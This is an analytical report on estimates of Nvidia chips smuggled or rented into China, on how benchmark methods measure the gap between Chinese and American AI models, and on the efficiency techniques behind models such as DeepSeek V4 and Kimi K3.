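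Epoch AI used two methods to estimate that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The first starts with chips leaving legitimate supply chains. Epoch AI added up every case that prosecutors or journalists had reported, which came to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100 equivalents. It reduced the total to account for allegations that might be false or exaggerated, then scaled it up to 530,000, assuming that the authorities and the press detect about a quarter of the trade.

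The second method is based on black-market sellers inside China. In 2024 one newspaper investigation counted more than 70 of them and another nearly 100. Epoch AI assumed there were about 40 to 150 that year, each typically selling about 200 to 12,000 chips. It multiplied the number of sellers by their likely sales and added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own supply, which gave 700,000 chips. It then combined this estimate with the one from the first method, giving more weight to the first.

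The two methods agree fairly well, but the first depends heavily on two cases. Super Micro, an American server maker, and Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, account for almost 90% of the listed computing power. American prosecutors charged a Super Micro co-founder and others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers through a company in Southeast Asia. The indictment specifically alleges that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025, though other passages suggest prosecutors believe at least half of all the chips went there.

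Data-centre power capacity is one check on such claims. Grunewald points out that the servers a Bangkok firm reportedly received in the Super Micro case would have needed more than 100 megawatts of capacity, when Thailand had only a few hundred in total. The firm probably could not have run them all in Thailand.

Nvidia has called smuggling "a drop in the bucket" (Tom's Hardware, *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*). That is defensible as a description of smuggled chips' share of the world's AI compute, which Epoch AI estimates at about 3%, but the same quantity is about a third of the computing power inside China.

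### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. It rented many of them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, which was generally legal. When Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the American government's request, it found about 86,000 chips but not the other 50,000. Epoch AI counts the missing chips as 111,000 H100 equivalents, because it thinks most were Blackwells.

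Nvidia later said it had visited more of Megaspeed's warehouses and identified "substantially" all the chips, but it gave no number. It had told officials that it visited eight data-centre operators, two of which said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling and told The New York Times in October 2025 that it was a Singapore-based company that fully complied with American export rules. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, traced Megaspeed's ownership and found that its ultimate owners may have ties to China.

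Nvidia's position has shifted under questioning. In May 2025, Fortune reported, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and that the latest systems were too heavy to smuggle easily. That month Commerce Department investigators asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. Nvidia stresses that it did so voluntarily. The Commerce Department had neither put Megaspeed on the Entity List nor sent Nvidia an "is informed" letter, a notice that a supplier needs a licence to serve a particular customer.

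Two House committees interviewed Huang for 11 hours on 1 December 2026. In his prepared statement, he said that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. According to the Republican majority's summary, quoted in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026), he did not know or could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what checks it had made, or why it had stopped selling. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, said that Huang had admitted under oath that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China.

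Huang's written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee two days later, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), was more guarded about Megaspeed. He wrote that he "did not believe" the company was diverting chips, but that he had since seen media reports raising further questions. He promised that Nvidia would keep investigating, conceded that no company could stop smuggling alone, and announced a chief compliance officer and a board committee on export controls. His undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, whom American officials suspect of spying for China, adds to the doubts about how carefully Nvidia checked this customer. Huang denies giving her confidential information.

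It is still unclear where the 50,000 chips went. Huang's reported admission was about diversion in general, and the Justice Department is still investigating Megaspeed. According to Grunewald, two people who know the former executive also told The Information that she had helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips to China through Chinese companies. That would be half of all the chips in Epoch AI's estimate, but some may be the same chips Megaspeed bought.

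Senators did not always separate smuggling from rental. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, listed remote access beside smuggling as a way to "evade or outright violate" the controls (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Megaspeed has supplied Chinese developers with a great deal of computing power, even if every missing chip turns up in Malaysia.

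### The 1.5-gigawatt estimate

The highest recent estimate comes from SemiAnalysis, which wrote in November 2026 that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. Nanos and colleagues repeated the figure on 4 December and gave some of the evidence for it.

The number of chips that a given amount of power can run depends on what the power figure includes. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs* converts 1.5 gigawatts to as many as 1.5 million chips, which allows one kilowatt per chip, about what a B200 draws by itself. Including its share of server power and cooling, an H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts and a B200 about 2, so 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.1 million H100s or 750,000 B200s. Those B200s would have the computing power of 1.7 million H100s.

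| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 only | 140,000 (20,000 to 800,000) | about 100,000 |
| ChinaTalk | to end of 2025 | 378,000 (191,000 to 1 million) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | to end of 2025 | 466,000 (211,000 to 1.1 million) | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) |
| Nanos and colleagues | to late 2026 | 750,000 to 1.1 million | 1.1 to 1.7 million |

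ChinaTalk's estimate and Epoch AI's black-market model both build on work by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), so the agreement among the first three estimates is weaker evidence than it looks. SemiAnalysis instead compares the chips that leave factories with the data centres it can find outside China, and year after year the factories have shipped more chips than it can account for.

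SemiAnalysis's estimate also covers most of another year. Epoch AI's 466,000 chips would draw about 0.75 gigawatts. Another year of smuggling at the 2025 rate, with more Blackwell chips, would bring the total to about 1.3 gigawatts. So SemiAnalysis's figure is high but does not contradict the others.

Nanos and colleagues support it with trade statistics, in which China records 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending. Most of that gap need not be suspicious, because China records imports by where they were made, while Taiwan records exports by where it ships them. A server shipped from Taiwan to China through Malaysia counts as Taiwanese in China's figures and as an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's.

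The prices are better evidence. Servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia were worth $350,000 to $450,000 on average, which is about the price of a server with eight advanced Nvidia chips and far more than that of an ordinary server. Nanos and colleagues put the visible trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 for eight chips, that would buy about 220,000 chips, equivalent to 220,000 H100s if they are Hoppers or 500,000 if they are B200s. Some of the money must have gone on ordinary servers, which are in the same customs category.

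Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. If the whole difference was smuggled AI servers, they contained about 64,000 chips, or a seventh of Epoch AI's total.

### Chips from foreign foundries

In the largest known case, which led to the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, TSMC unknowingly made processors for Huawei. In March 2025 CSIS reported, citing government sources, that TSMC had made more than 2 million of these dies. That is enough for a million Ascend 910Cs, equivalent to 500,000 to 760,000 H100s depending on how many failed in packaging.

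Estimates of Huawei's output already include these dies, so much of that output was not really domestic. In 2025 Patel and colleagues expected the stock to run out within nine months. Nobody has published a count of other Chinese designs that foreign foundries made by mistake. There may be some, because McGuire warned in May 2026 that foundries no longer had to look closely for Chinese shell companies.

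### Rental in third countries

Renting is probably the largest foreign source of computing power for Chinese developers and the one with the fewest records. ChinaTalk's figure of 2.8 million H100 equivalents includes rented chips. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 1.2 million from domestic production and legal imports at the end of 2025, plus 660,000 from smuggling. Subtracting both leaves an indirect estimate of about 900,000 for rental.

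Grunewald's estimate implies fewer rented chips. He thinks that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute, which would put the number rented at around 400,000 to 500,000 if Epoch AI is right about the rest. But the top of ChinaTalk's range, 4.8 million, would leave room for almost 3 million rented chips.

The 86,000 chips Nvidia found in its audit of Megaspeed had the computing power of 86,000 to about 200,000 H100s, depending on the mix of models. Megaspeed alone could therefore have supplied a tenth or more of the computing power that Chinese developers rented abroad.

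The supply had begun to shrink by early December 2026. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Super Micro had reportedly told customers there that they could not deliver servers already on order. Some data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and banks had paused loans for related projects.

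### The combined total

The table is in millions of H100 equivalents, with ranges in brackets. The ranges for domestic chips and rental are rough.

| Source of compute | Available at end of 2025 | Added in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed H20s and H200s | 0.2 | 0.04 to 0.1 |
| Domestic chips and older legal imports | 1.0 (0.7 to 1.2) | 1.1 (0.7 to 1.7) |
| of which dies from foreign foundries | 0.5 to 0.8 | little |
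| Smuggled chips | 0.7 (0.3 to 1.6) | 0.5 (0.2 to 1.0) |
| Rented abroad | 0.9 (0.4 to 2.9) | unknown |
| Bought by subsidiaries abroad | 0 to 2.0, overlaps with rental | little after May |
| **Chinese total** | **2.8 (1.8 to 4.8)** | **1.7, plus rental** |
| **American total** | **about 16.5** | **about 17 from Nvidia alone** |

The total for 2025 leaves out the subsidiaries' purchases to avoid counting chips twice. For smuggling in 2026, the low figure assumes the $11 billion of servers held Hoppers, and the high figure is the difference between SemiAnalysis's and Epoch AI's estimates. The American figures assume that American companies have three-quarters of the world's AI compute and receive three-quarters of Nvidia's 2026 output. For 2026, they leave out the chips Google designs for itself.

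At the end of 2025, the United States had about six times as much AI compute as China. Without smuggled and rented chips, it would have had about 14 times as much, which would add about four months to China's lag if effective compute grows 15-fold a year. These chips, which the controls were meant to keep from Chinese developers, have therefore made the policy much less effective, but they have not brought China close to parity. One xAI site has about 555,000 Blackwell chips, according to Kumar and Sahu, which gives it nearly half as much computing power as all Chinese firms had at the end of 2025.

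The ratio of American to Chinese compute probably grew in 2026. American companies added about ten times as much compute as China gained from production, licensed sales and smuggling. To keep the ratio at six, Chinese developers would have had to more than double the compute they rented abroad. They may have done so, but nobody has counted, and repeating it will be much harder now that large rentals need a licence. Beijing could replace some of the lost rentals by letting in the H200s in Hong Kong, which would increase China's known additions for the year by about a third.

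### What the records miss

Public records contain very little evidence of the illegal trade. C4ADS searched Chinese government records covering July 2025 to January 2026 and found universities and research institutes buying 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million. It also found 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million in Southeast Asian trade data for 2023 to 2025. At the same price per chip, the smuggled chips in Epoch AI's central estimate would be worth about $14 billion, roughly a thousand times what C4ADS found. C4ADS counted only chips named in the documents and says its findings almost certainly understate the trade.

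Epoch AI's estimate therefore depends on how much smuggling goes undetected, which nobody can observe. It assumes that about a quarter is detected, based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, but considers anything from 10% to 80% possible. At a 10% detection rate, the same list of cases would imply eight times as much smuggling as at 80%.

The cases on the list are unlikely to be typical. Dealers have to advertise, which lets reporters find them, but a company that arranges its own shipments leaves less evidence. The number of reported cases also rises when the authorities investigate more. Taiwanese prosecutors searched 12 sites in May 2026, and Congress is now demanding records from Nvidia and the Commerce Department, so a jump in reported cases in 2027 would not prove that smuggling had increased.

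SemiAnalysis's method can also overcount the chips that went to China. Its analysts may wrongly include chips from a data centre they failed to find in India or the Gulf, or chips that are in warehouses or in transit.

Rental is even harder to trace. The chips never enter China, so customs statistics don't record it. The customer may be a subsidiary or an intermediary with an unfamiliar name, and data-centre operators have little reason to publish their customers' names. The licence applications due by 17 February 2027 should give BIS its first systematic count of the larger contracts, but that count will exclude smaller rentals and those from data centres inside the United States.

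## Model tests: how far Chinese models trail American ones

At the end of 2025, China had only about a sixth as much AI compute as the United States, yet estimates of how far its models trailed American ones in 2026 range from a few weeks to eight months. In July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) treated Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 as the end of the American lead. A week earlier, a US government laboratory had put another new Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, about six months behind. The estimates differ mostly because the evaluators chose to measure different things.

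### Ways of measuring the gap

The simplest measure is the difference between two models' scores on one benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks. It stops being useful once both models get nearly everything right. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 90.9%, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Those scores are little help in judging which model is better at harder science. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks models, dropped the test from its index in September for this reason.

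An evaluator can instead find the date when an American model first reached the Chinese model's present level. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) calls the time since that date the backward-looking gap. The forward-looking gap is the time China will need to match today's best American model, so it has to be forecast.

Measuring months of delay requires a single scale for many different tests. Researchers borrow one from exam marking, called item response theory. In its simplest form:

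probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

Here θ is the model's capability and δ is the difficulty of the task. Researchers find the values that best fit all the results, which lets them compare models evaluated on different tests. Epoch AI builds its Capabilities Index in a similar way.

Other evaluators ask people which answers they prefer. Arena, a public website, shows users two anonymous answers to the same prompt and turns their votes into ratings like those of chess players. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) used these ratings for its much-quoted gap of 2.7%. The Next Web (2026) gives the underlying figures for March 2026, which were 1,503 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 1,464 for ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0-Preview. The 2.7% is the 39-point difference divided by the lower rating, so it is not a gap of 2.7 percentage points on a test. The percentage also means little, because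 the scale's zero is arbitrary. The 39 points are more informative:

share of votes for the stronger model = 1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 56%

In May 2023, GPT-4's rating from user votes was over 1,300 and the best Chinese model's was under 1,000, according to Fortune (2026). At those ratings, GPT-4 would have won at least 85% of votes between the two. The gap has since nearly closed, but users also vote on style, and few ask questions hard enough to reveal differences between the best models.

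The gap between Chinese and American models shows more clearly on long tasks that a model must carry out by itself. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated attack on a corporate network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the two most reliable American models. The network had no active defenders, so the test probably overstates every model's ability.

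METR's current test of how long a task AI systems can complete included no Chinese models when the LessWrong post *Some (over) simplified explanation to the METR anthropic article* examined the data in spring 2026.

Finally, some evaluators keep their questions private, so that developers can't train on them.

### DeepSeek V4 and Claude Opus 4.6: level, or six months apart

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's AI testing body, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. Some of its results were:

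| Test | Questions | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school competition mathematics) | public | 97% | 92% |
| FrontierScience (expert-level science) | public | 74% | 72% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | public | 90% | 91% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing faults in software) | public | 74% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | public | 32% | 46% |
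| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | private | 44% | 60% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | mostly private | 46% | 63% |

The models are about level on the first three tests. V4 was also roughly as capable as Opus 4.6 on the tests DeepSeek chose, and Opus 4.6 had come out about two months before V4. But CAISI (2026) combined all its tests and found that V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025, eight months before V4.

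CAISI gave Opus 4.6 a combined rating of 999 and V4 a rating of 800. On its scale, a 400-point difference means ten times the odds of solving a task. If V4 has an even chance of solving a task, Opus 4.6 has a 76% chance.

CAISI belongs to the same department as BIS, but it committed to its tests before it saw the results. A more serious weakness is that two tests carried 40% of the weight, because CAISI weights its five subject areas equally and two of them, hacking and abstract reasoning, contained only one test each. CAISI also estimated V4's hacking score from a sample of the tasks.

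### From DeepSeek R1 to Kimi K3

When Washington introduced the first chip controls in late 2022, some experts put the American lead at three years or more, according to *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026). Epoch AI has measured a much shorter lag. From 2023 to late 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14. Every model at the frontier in that period was American.

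DeepSeek narrowed the gap in January 2025 with R1, its first major reasoning model. R1 scored 139.3 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, above OpenAI's o1-mini of September 2024 (136.6) but below the full o1 of December 2024 (142.7). In February, R1 briefly matched the top American model on Arena. DeepSeek's May update of R1 still scored just below o1. Alibaba's Qwen3 passed o1 in July, seven months after o1's release.

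The gap widened in the second half of 2025, when the best Chinese scores stayed at about 145 while Google's Gemini 3 Pro raised the American best to 154. OpenAI's o3 had passed 145 in April, so by December China was about eight months behind. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November, did not close the gap, though CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time.

DeepSeek V4 left the lag about where it was, if CAISI's estimate of eight months is right. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) gave V4 52 points on its index, behind Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 with 54 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with 60. Epoch AI found a shorter lag in early 2026, when the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, trailed the best closed models by an average of four months and 8 index points. Epoch AI calculates that the frontier has gained 14 points a year since late 2024.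 At that rate, 8 points would take about seven months, so a gap that size after only four months suggests that American models were improving unusually fast.

In June, GLM-5.2 appeared to narrow the gap. CAISI found it similar to GPT-5.2, which had been released six months earlier. But CAISI's evaluation left out the abstract puzzles on which DeepSeek V4 had done badly. On the private PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and V4 scored 44%, a difference within the margin of error, while Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's most powerful model at the time, scored 80%. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that the gap also narrowed on a Bloomberg Intelligence index, from 9% in May to 6% in June. The average over the previous year had been 10% to 15%.

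China came closest on 16 July with Kimi K3. It tied in Arena's text ranking with GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released a week earlier, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). It also ranked first for building web pages, with a rating of 1,679 against 1,631 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. But The Decoder reported that it got about 39% right on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, while some American models got close to 90%.

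Scaling01 calculated that Kimi K3 lagged by 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Artificial Analysis index and by 4.4 to 5.3 months on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where it estimated a score of 155.5 from the first available results. Scaling01 trusts the Epoch figure more because Artificial Analysis gives 58% of the weight to agent tasks and short programming problems. The agent tasks resemble everyday work, so the index is a good guide for customers but measures general capability less well.

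Even by the second figure, the gap has narrowed since December. The difference between the best American and Chinese scores fell from about 9 points to 4.5, with Claude Fable 5 at about 160.

### The models of late 2026

Artificial Analysis revised its index several times in 2026, so the gaps below are not all on the same scale.

| Date | Version | Leading American model | Leading Chinese model | Gap in points |
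|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | early v4 | GPT-5.5 (60) | Kimi K2.6 (54) | 6 |
| July | early v4 | Claude Fable 5 | Kimi K3 | 3 |
| September | v4.3 | Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra (53) | Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 (44) | 9 |
| 23 October | v4.3.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 (58) | Kimi K3.1 Pro (55) | 3 |
| 27 October | v5 | Claude Opus 5.5 (58) | Kimi K3.1 Pro (46) | 12 |
| November | probably v5 | Claude Fable 5.2 (65) | Kimi K3.1 Pro (46) | 19 |

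The gap between Chinese and American models widened from 3 points to 9 between July and September, but only half of that increase came from new American models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. The other half came from a wider gap between Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5, which were 3 points apart in July and 6 apart in September, according to results copied by The Code, although neither model had changed.

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October. It has the same base as Kimi K3 but had much more reinforcement learning (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that it scored 2 points more than GPT-6 Astra and ranked second to Claude Opus 5.5. Four days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5 of its index, which gives 60% of the weight to tests with private questions or answers. On this version, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 11 points behind GPT-6 Astra.

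In early October, before Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a record-low gap of about 3%. On the September version of the Artificial Analysis index, the best Chinese models scored 17% below the best American ones.

The gap widened again in November. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gave Anthropic's new model 65 points, 19 more than Kimi K3.1 Pro had received in October. These scores do not convert directly into a lag in months, but they allow a minimum estimate. GPT-6 Astra had passed Kimi K3.1 Pro's level in September, on the version 5 tests. If Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best Chinese model in early December, China was more than two months behind.

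The lag is always shortest on the day a Chinese company releases a strong model, and it grows until the next strong release. Most headlines about China catching up appear on those days. Kimi K3 was a month and a half behind on release by the Artificial Analysis measure, and its lag would have grown by another three months by mid-October if no better Chinese model had replaced it.

### What distorts the figures

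A developer can raise its scores by training on questions like those in well-known benchmarks. Artificial Analysis said it added private tests in September "to prevent gaming". SPAR (2026), a research programme on AI safety, compared 194 results published by developers with independent results for the same models. The developers' scores were 5 percentage points higher on average, with no significant difference between American and Chinese companies. This is evidence against the idea that Chinese companies inflate their published scores more than American ones do. But the comparison can't rule out that Chinese companies train more heavily on public questions, because such training would raise the independent scores too.

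Kimi K3.1 Pro's fall in the new index may not be evidence of this, because Artificial Analysis changed what the tests cover as well as how secret they are. It added tests of scientific research and harder programming, and American models may be better at those subjects. Chinese models also do well on some private tests. In FrontierCode 2.0, a private benchmark, graders judge whether a project's maintainers would accept a model's changes to their code. *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨, 2026) reports that V4.1 Flash, a small model from DeepSeek, scored 28%, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 25.7% and Kimi K3.1 Pro 25.5%.

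Developers also choose which tests to publish, and their selection can overstate a model's ability. Moonshot reported results from 35 tests of Kimi K3, which beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Twenty-four of the tests covered vision or agent tasks. None covered hacking, biology or very long documents, and scaling01 found no serious mathematics among them. Hacking tests, by contrast, will now understate what Moonshot can build, because the company deliberately weakened Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits.

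**Unreleased models.** Lags measured with public tests are usually counted from the American model's release, even if the developer had the capability months earlier. Anthropic's staff could use Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. The company gave it to selected organisations on 7 April and released the closely related Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Kimi K3 scored slightly below Fable 5 on the Artificial Analysis index, so its lag is 1.2 months if counted from 9 June. If Mythos Preview was at least as good as Fable 5, the lag is 3.3 months from Mythos Preview's limited release and 4.7 months from its first use inside Anthropic.

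The longest of those figures is close to the lag on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Unreleased models hardly affect that lag, because other American models had passed Kimi K3's level by early March. A LessWrong post, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, made a similar correction for Kimi K2.6, raising the lag from under two months to about six. It assumed that Moonshot released its model within a couple of weeks of finishing it. If Chinese companies also hold models back, the correction should be smaller.

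The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, or training on the outputs of other models, in this case American ones, may explain why Kimi K3 is so uneven. If so, its scores would still reflect the abilities users get, but they would be a poor guide to how far Chinese laboratories could get without American models to learn from.

**Cost per task.** Evaluators usually test models at their highest setting, where a model can spend a long time on each problem. In the Artificial Analysis tests, Claude Fable 5.2 took an average of 44 minutes and cost $26.54 per task. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* lists a cost of $2.11 per task for that model, but on an older and easier set of tests. Results from July allow a fairer comparison. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Kimi K3 cost $0.94 per task, while Claude Fable 5 scored 3 points higher and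 cost $2.75. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 2 points higher than Kimi K3 and cost only $1.04.

Buyers on a fixed budget might therefore see a smaller gap than the rankings show. According to a calculation in the LessWrong post on METR's data, Chinese models could match the best Western ones by trying each task twice, and would still cost less. A model that succeeds half the time has a 75% chance of succeeding at least once in two independent attempts. Retrying helps only if someone can tell which attempt worked, and a model often fails the same task repeatedly for the same reason.

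The Chinese advantage on price is recent and does not hold on every test. In 2025 CAISI found that DeepSeek's models cost more and performed worse than American ones. By April 2026, DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven tests, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more. These comparisons use the prices companies charge, which may be lower than the cost of running the models.

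**Model tests don't measure how many customers a developer can serve.** Evaluators need only enough chips to run a few copies of a model, while its developer needs enough to serve all its customers. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 on H200s and B200s, which DeepSeek cannot freely buy. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly twice as many as V4, so it needs more memory to run. A company with too few chips can publish an excellent score for a model that it can offer only slowly or to few people. It might also train a smaller model that it has enough chips to serve, and its scores would then understate the quality of its research.

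### The size of the gap and its cause

The best Chinese models released from April to July 2026 were about four to eight months behind American ones at release, according to estimates that combine many kinds of test. Claims of parity or a gap of only weeks come from narrower evidence, mainly human votes, programming tests and developers' own selections. The gap on the Artificial Analysis index had widened by late November. It is unclear how many months that represents, though Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, reported a projected lag of up to nine months.

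The tests are also evidence that Chinese models have not hit a ceiling so far. The best Chinese score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by about 10 points between December 2025 and July 2026, slightly faster than the frontier's average pace since late 2024. It is harder to tell whether the lag is steady or slowly widening, because each score is uncertain by two or three points either way, or about two months of progress, and a new release can move the lag by several months. A lag that grew by three months a year would be hard to detect in records this short.

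Kumar and Sahu conclude from DeepSeek V4's results and Stanford's 2.7% that the controls widened the gap in chips without creating a significant gap in models. But the tests compare China with the United States, and judging the controls requires comparing China with what it would have achieved without them. The same test scores are consistent with two different effects of the controls. If Chinese models would otherwise have caught up, the controls may account for the whole lag. If a shortage of money would have kept them six months behind anyway, the controls have added little.

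The timing doesn't settle the question either. The lag shortened after 2022, but in that period Chinese companies were still getting large numbers of foreign chips and learning from published American research. A lag of four to eight months is close to what one would expect from a sixfold shortage of compute, whatever caused the shortage.

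## Reports from Chinese developers: training with fewer chips

A laboratory's technical reports, prices and public remarks give some evidence of whether it is behind because it lacks chips, money or ideas, which test scores can't show. But each company chooses what to disclose.

### DeepSeek-V3's 57 days

DeepSeek trained V3, its main model of December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, according to Tom's Hardware. The company reported using 2.788 million chip-hours, which gives the length of the run:

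2,788,000 chip-hours ÷ 2,048 chips ≈ 1,361 hours ≈ 57 days

At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, training V3 cost $5.576 million. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that the figure excludes earlier research and ablation experiments, in which researchers remove one part of a design to see what it contributes. The figure also excludes salaries, data and the reinforcement learning that later turned V3 into R1.

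The reported chip-hours are plausible. V3's pretraining took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which over those hours averages roughly 330 trillion operations a second per chip, a third of the chip's peak speed on 16-bit numbers. Many well-run training jobs reach a similar share of peak speed.

The research behind the model must have cost several times as much as the final run. Epoch AI estimated that final runs took 12% of research compute at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax. If DeepSeek's share was similar, the company used $25 million to $45 million of computing in all.

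### How the models save computing power

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a mixture-of-experts model, most of the parameters in each layer belong to many small networks, called experts, and a trained router picks a few of them for each token. Each layer of DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 384 such experts, of which the router picks six, according to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Every token also passes through one shared expert. V4-Pro therefore uses only 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters on each token, and does about 3% of the arithmetic that a conventional model of its size would need. Kimi K3 uses 16 of 896 experts, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026).

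This saves arithmetic but not memory, because the chips must still hold every expert. Tokens also have to travel to whichever chip holds the expert they need. DeepSeek's engineers process the experts in groups, so that the chips work on one group while data for the next is in transit. They calculated that 1 GB/s of link speed for every 6.1 trillion operations a second is enough to keep these transfers from delaying the computation, and that faster links add little beyond that. The design suits a company whose chips have slow links, such as the H800, which Nvidia gave slower links to satisfy the 2022 rule.

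Long texts create a different memory problem. To avoid reprocessing everything for each new token, a model stores some numbers for every earlier token in a "key-value cache". In one common design, these take up 4,096 bytes per token in each layer. For a text of a million tokens and a model with 61 layers, like V4-Pro, the cache would need:

4,096 bytes × 61 layers × 1,000,000 tokens ≈ 250 gigabytes

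The common design's cache would not fit on three H100s, and it would serve only one user. V4-Pro merges every four tokens into one entry in about half its layers and every 128 tokens in the rest, and stores most of the numbers in 8 bits. DeepSeek says this shrinks the cache to about 2% of the common design's, or 5 gigabytes. DeepSeek compressed the cache further in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). Moonshot took a different approach with Kimi K3. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports that 69 of the model's 93 layers keep a fixed-size summary, so only the other 24 need more memory as the text grows.

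Sparse attention reduces the arithmetic on long texts. An ordinary model compares each token with all the earlier ones, so a text twice as long takes four times as many comparisons. In the V4-Pro layers that merge four tokens at a time, a million tokens become 250,000 entries. A small network scores all of them, and the model uses only the 1,024 highest-scoring entries, along with the most recent tokens. For a text of that length, V4-Pro needs 27% as many operations per token as its predecessor, V3.2, even though it activates more parameters.

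The savings on long texts matter most for agents and reasoning models, which generate a lot of text when serving users and during reinforcement learning. They matter less in pretraining, where DeepSeek started with passages of only about 4,000 tokens.

Developers also store and multiply numbers with fewer bits. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would fill 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits each but only 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits, which reduces the number of 96-gigabyte H20s needed to hold them from 59 to 15. Rounding introduces errors, so Moonshot simulated the rounding during later training stages to let the model adapt. This mainly saves memory. DeepSeek points out that on existing chips, multiplying a 4-bit number by an 8-bit one is no faster than multiplying two 8-bit numbers.

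Moonshot says that new designs, data and training recipes made Kimi K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to train as Kimi K2, released a year earlier. That gain is within the two- to threefold yearly improvement that the more cautious researchers estimate for the field as a whole, so it is not evidence that Chinese methods are improving faster than American ones.

### What the 2026 models took to train

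DeepSeek has been less open about V4's training than it was about V3's. Its account of the pretraining gives the model's size and the amount of data, but no chip-hours or type of chip. Moonshot's launch announcement for Kimi K3 leaves out the amount of data as well. Outsiders can still estimate the computation with a standard rule:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

| Model | Released | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations in pretraining |
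|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | April 2026 | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
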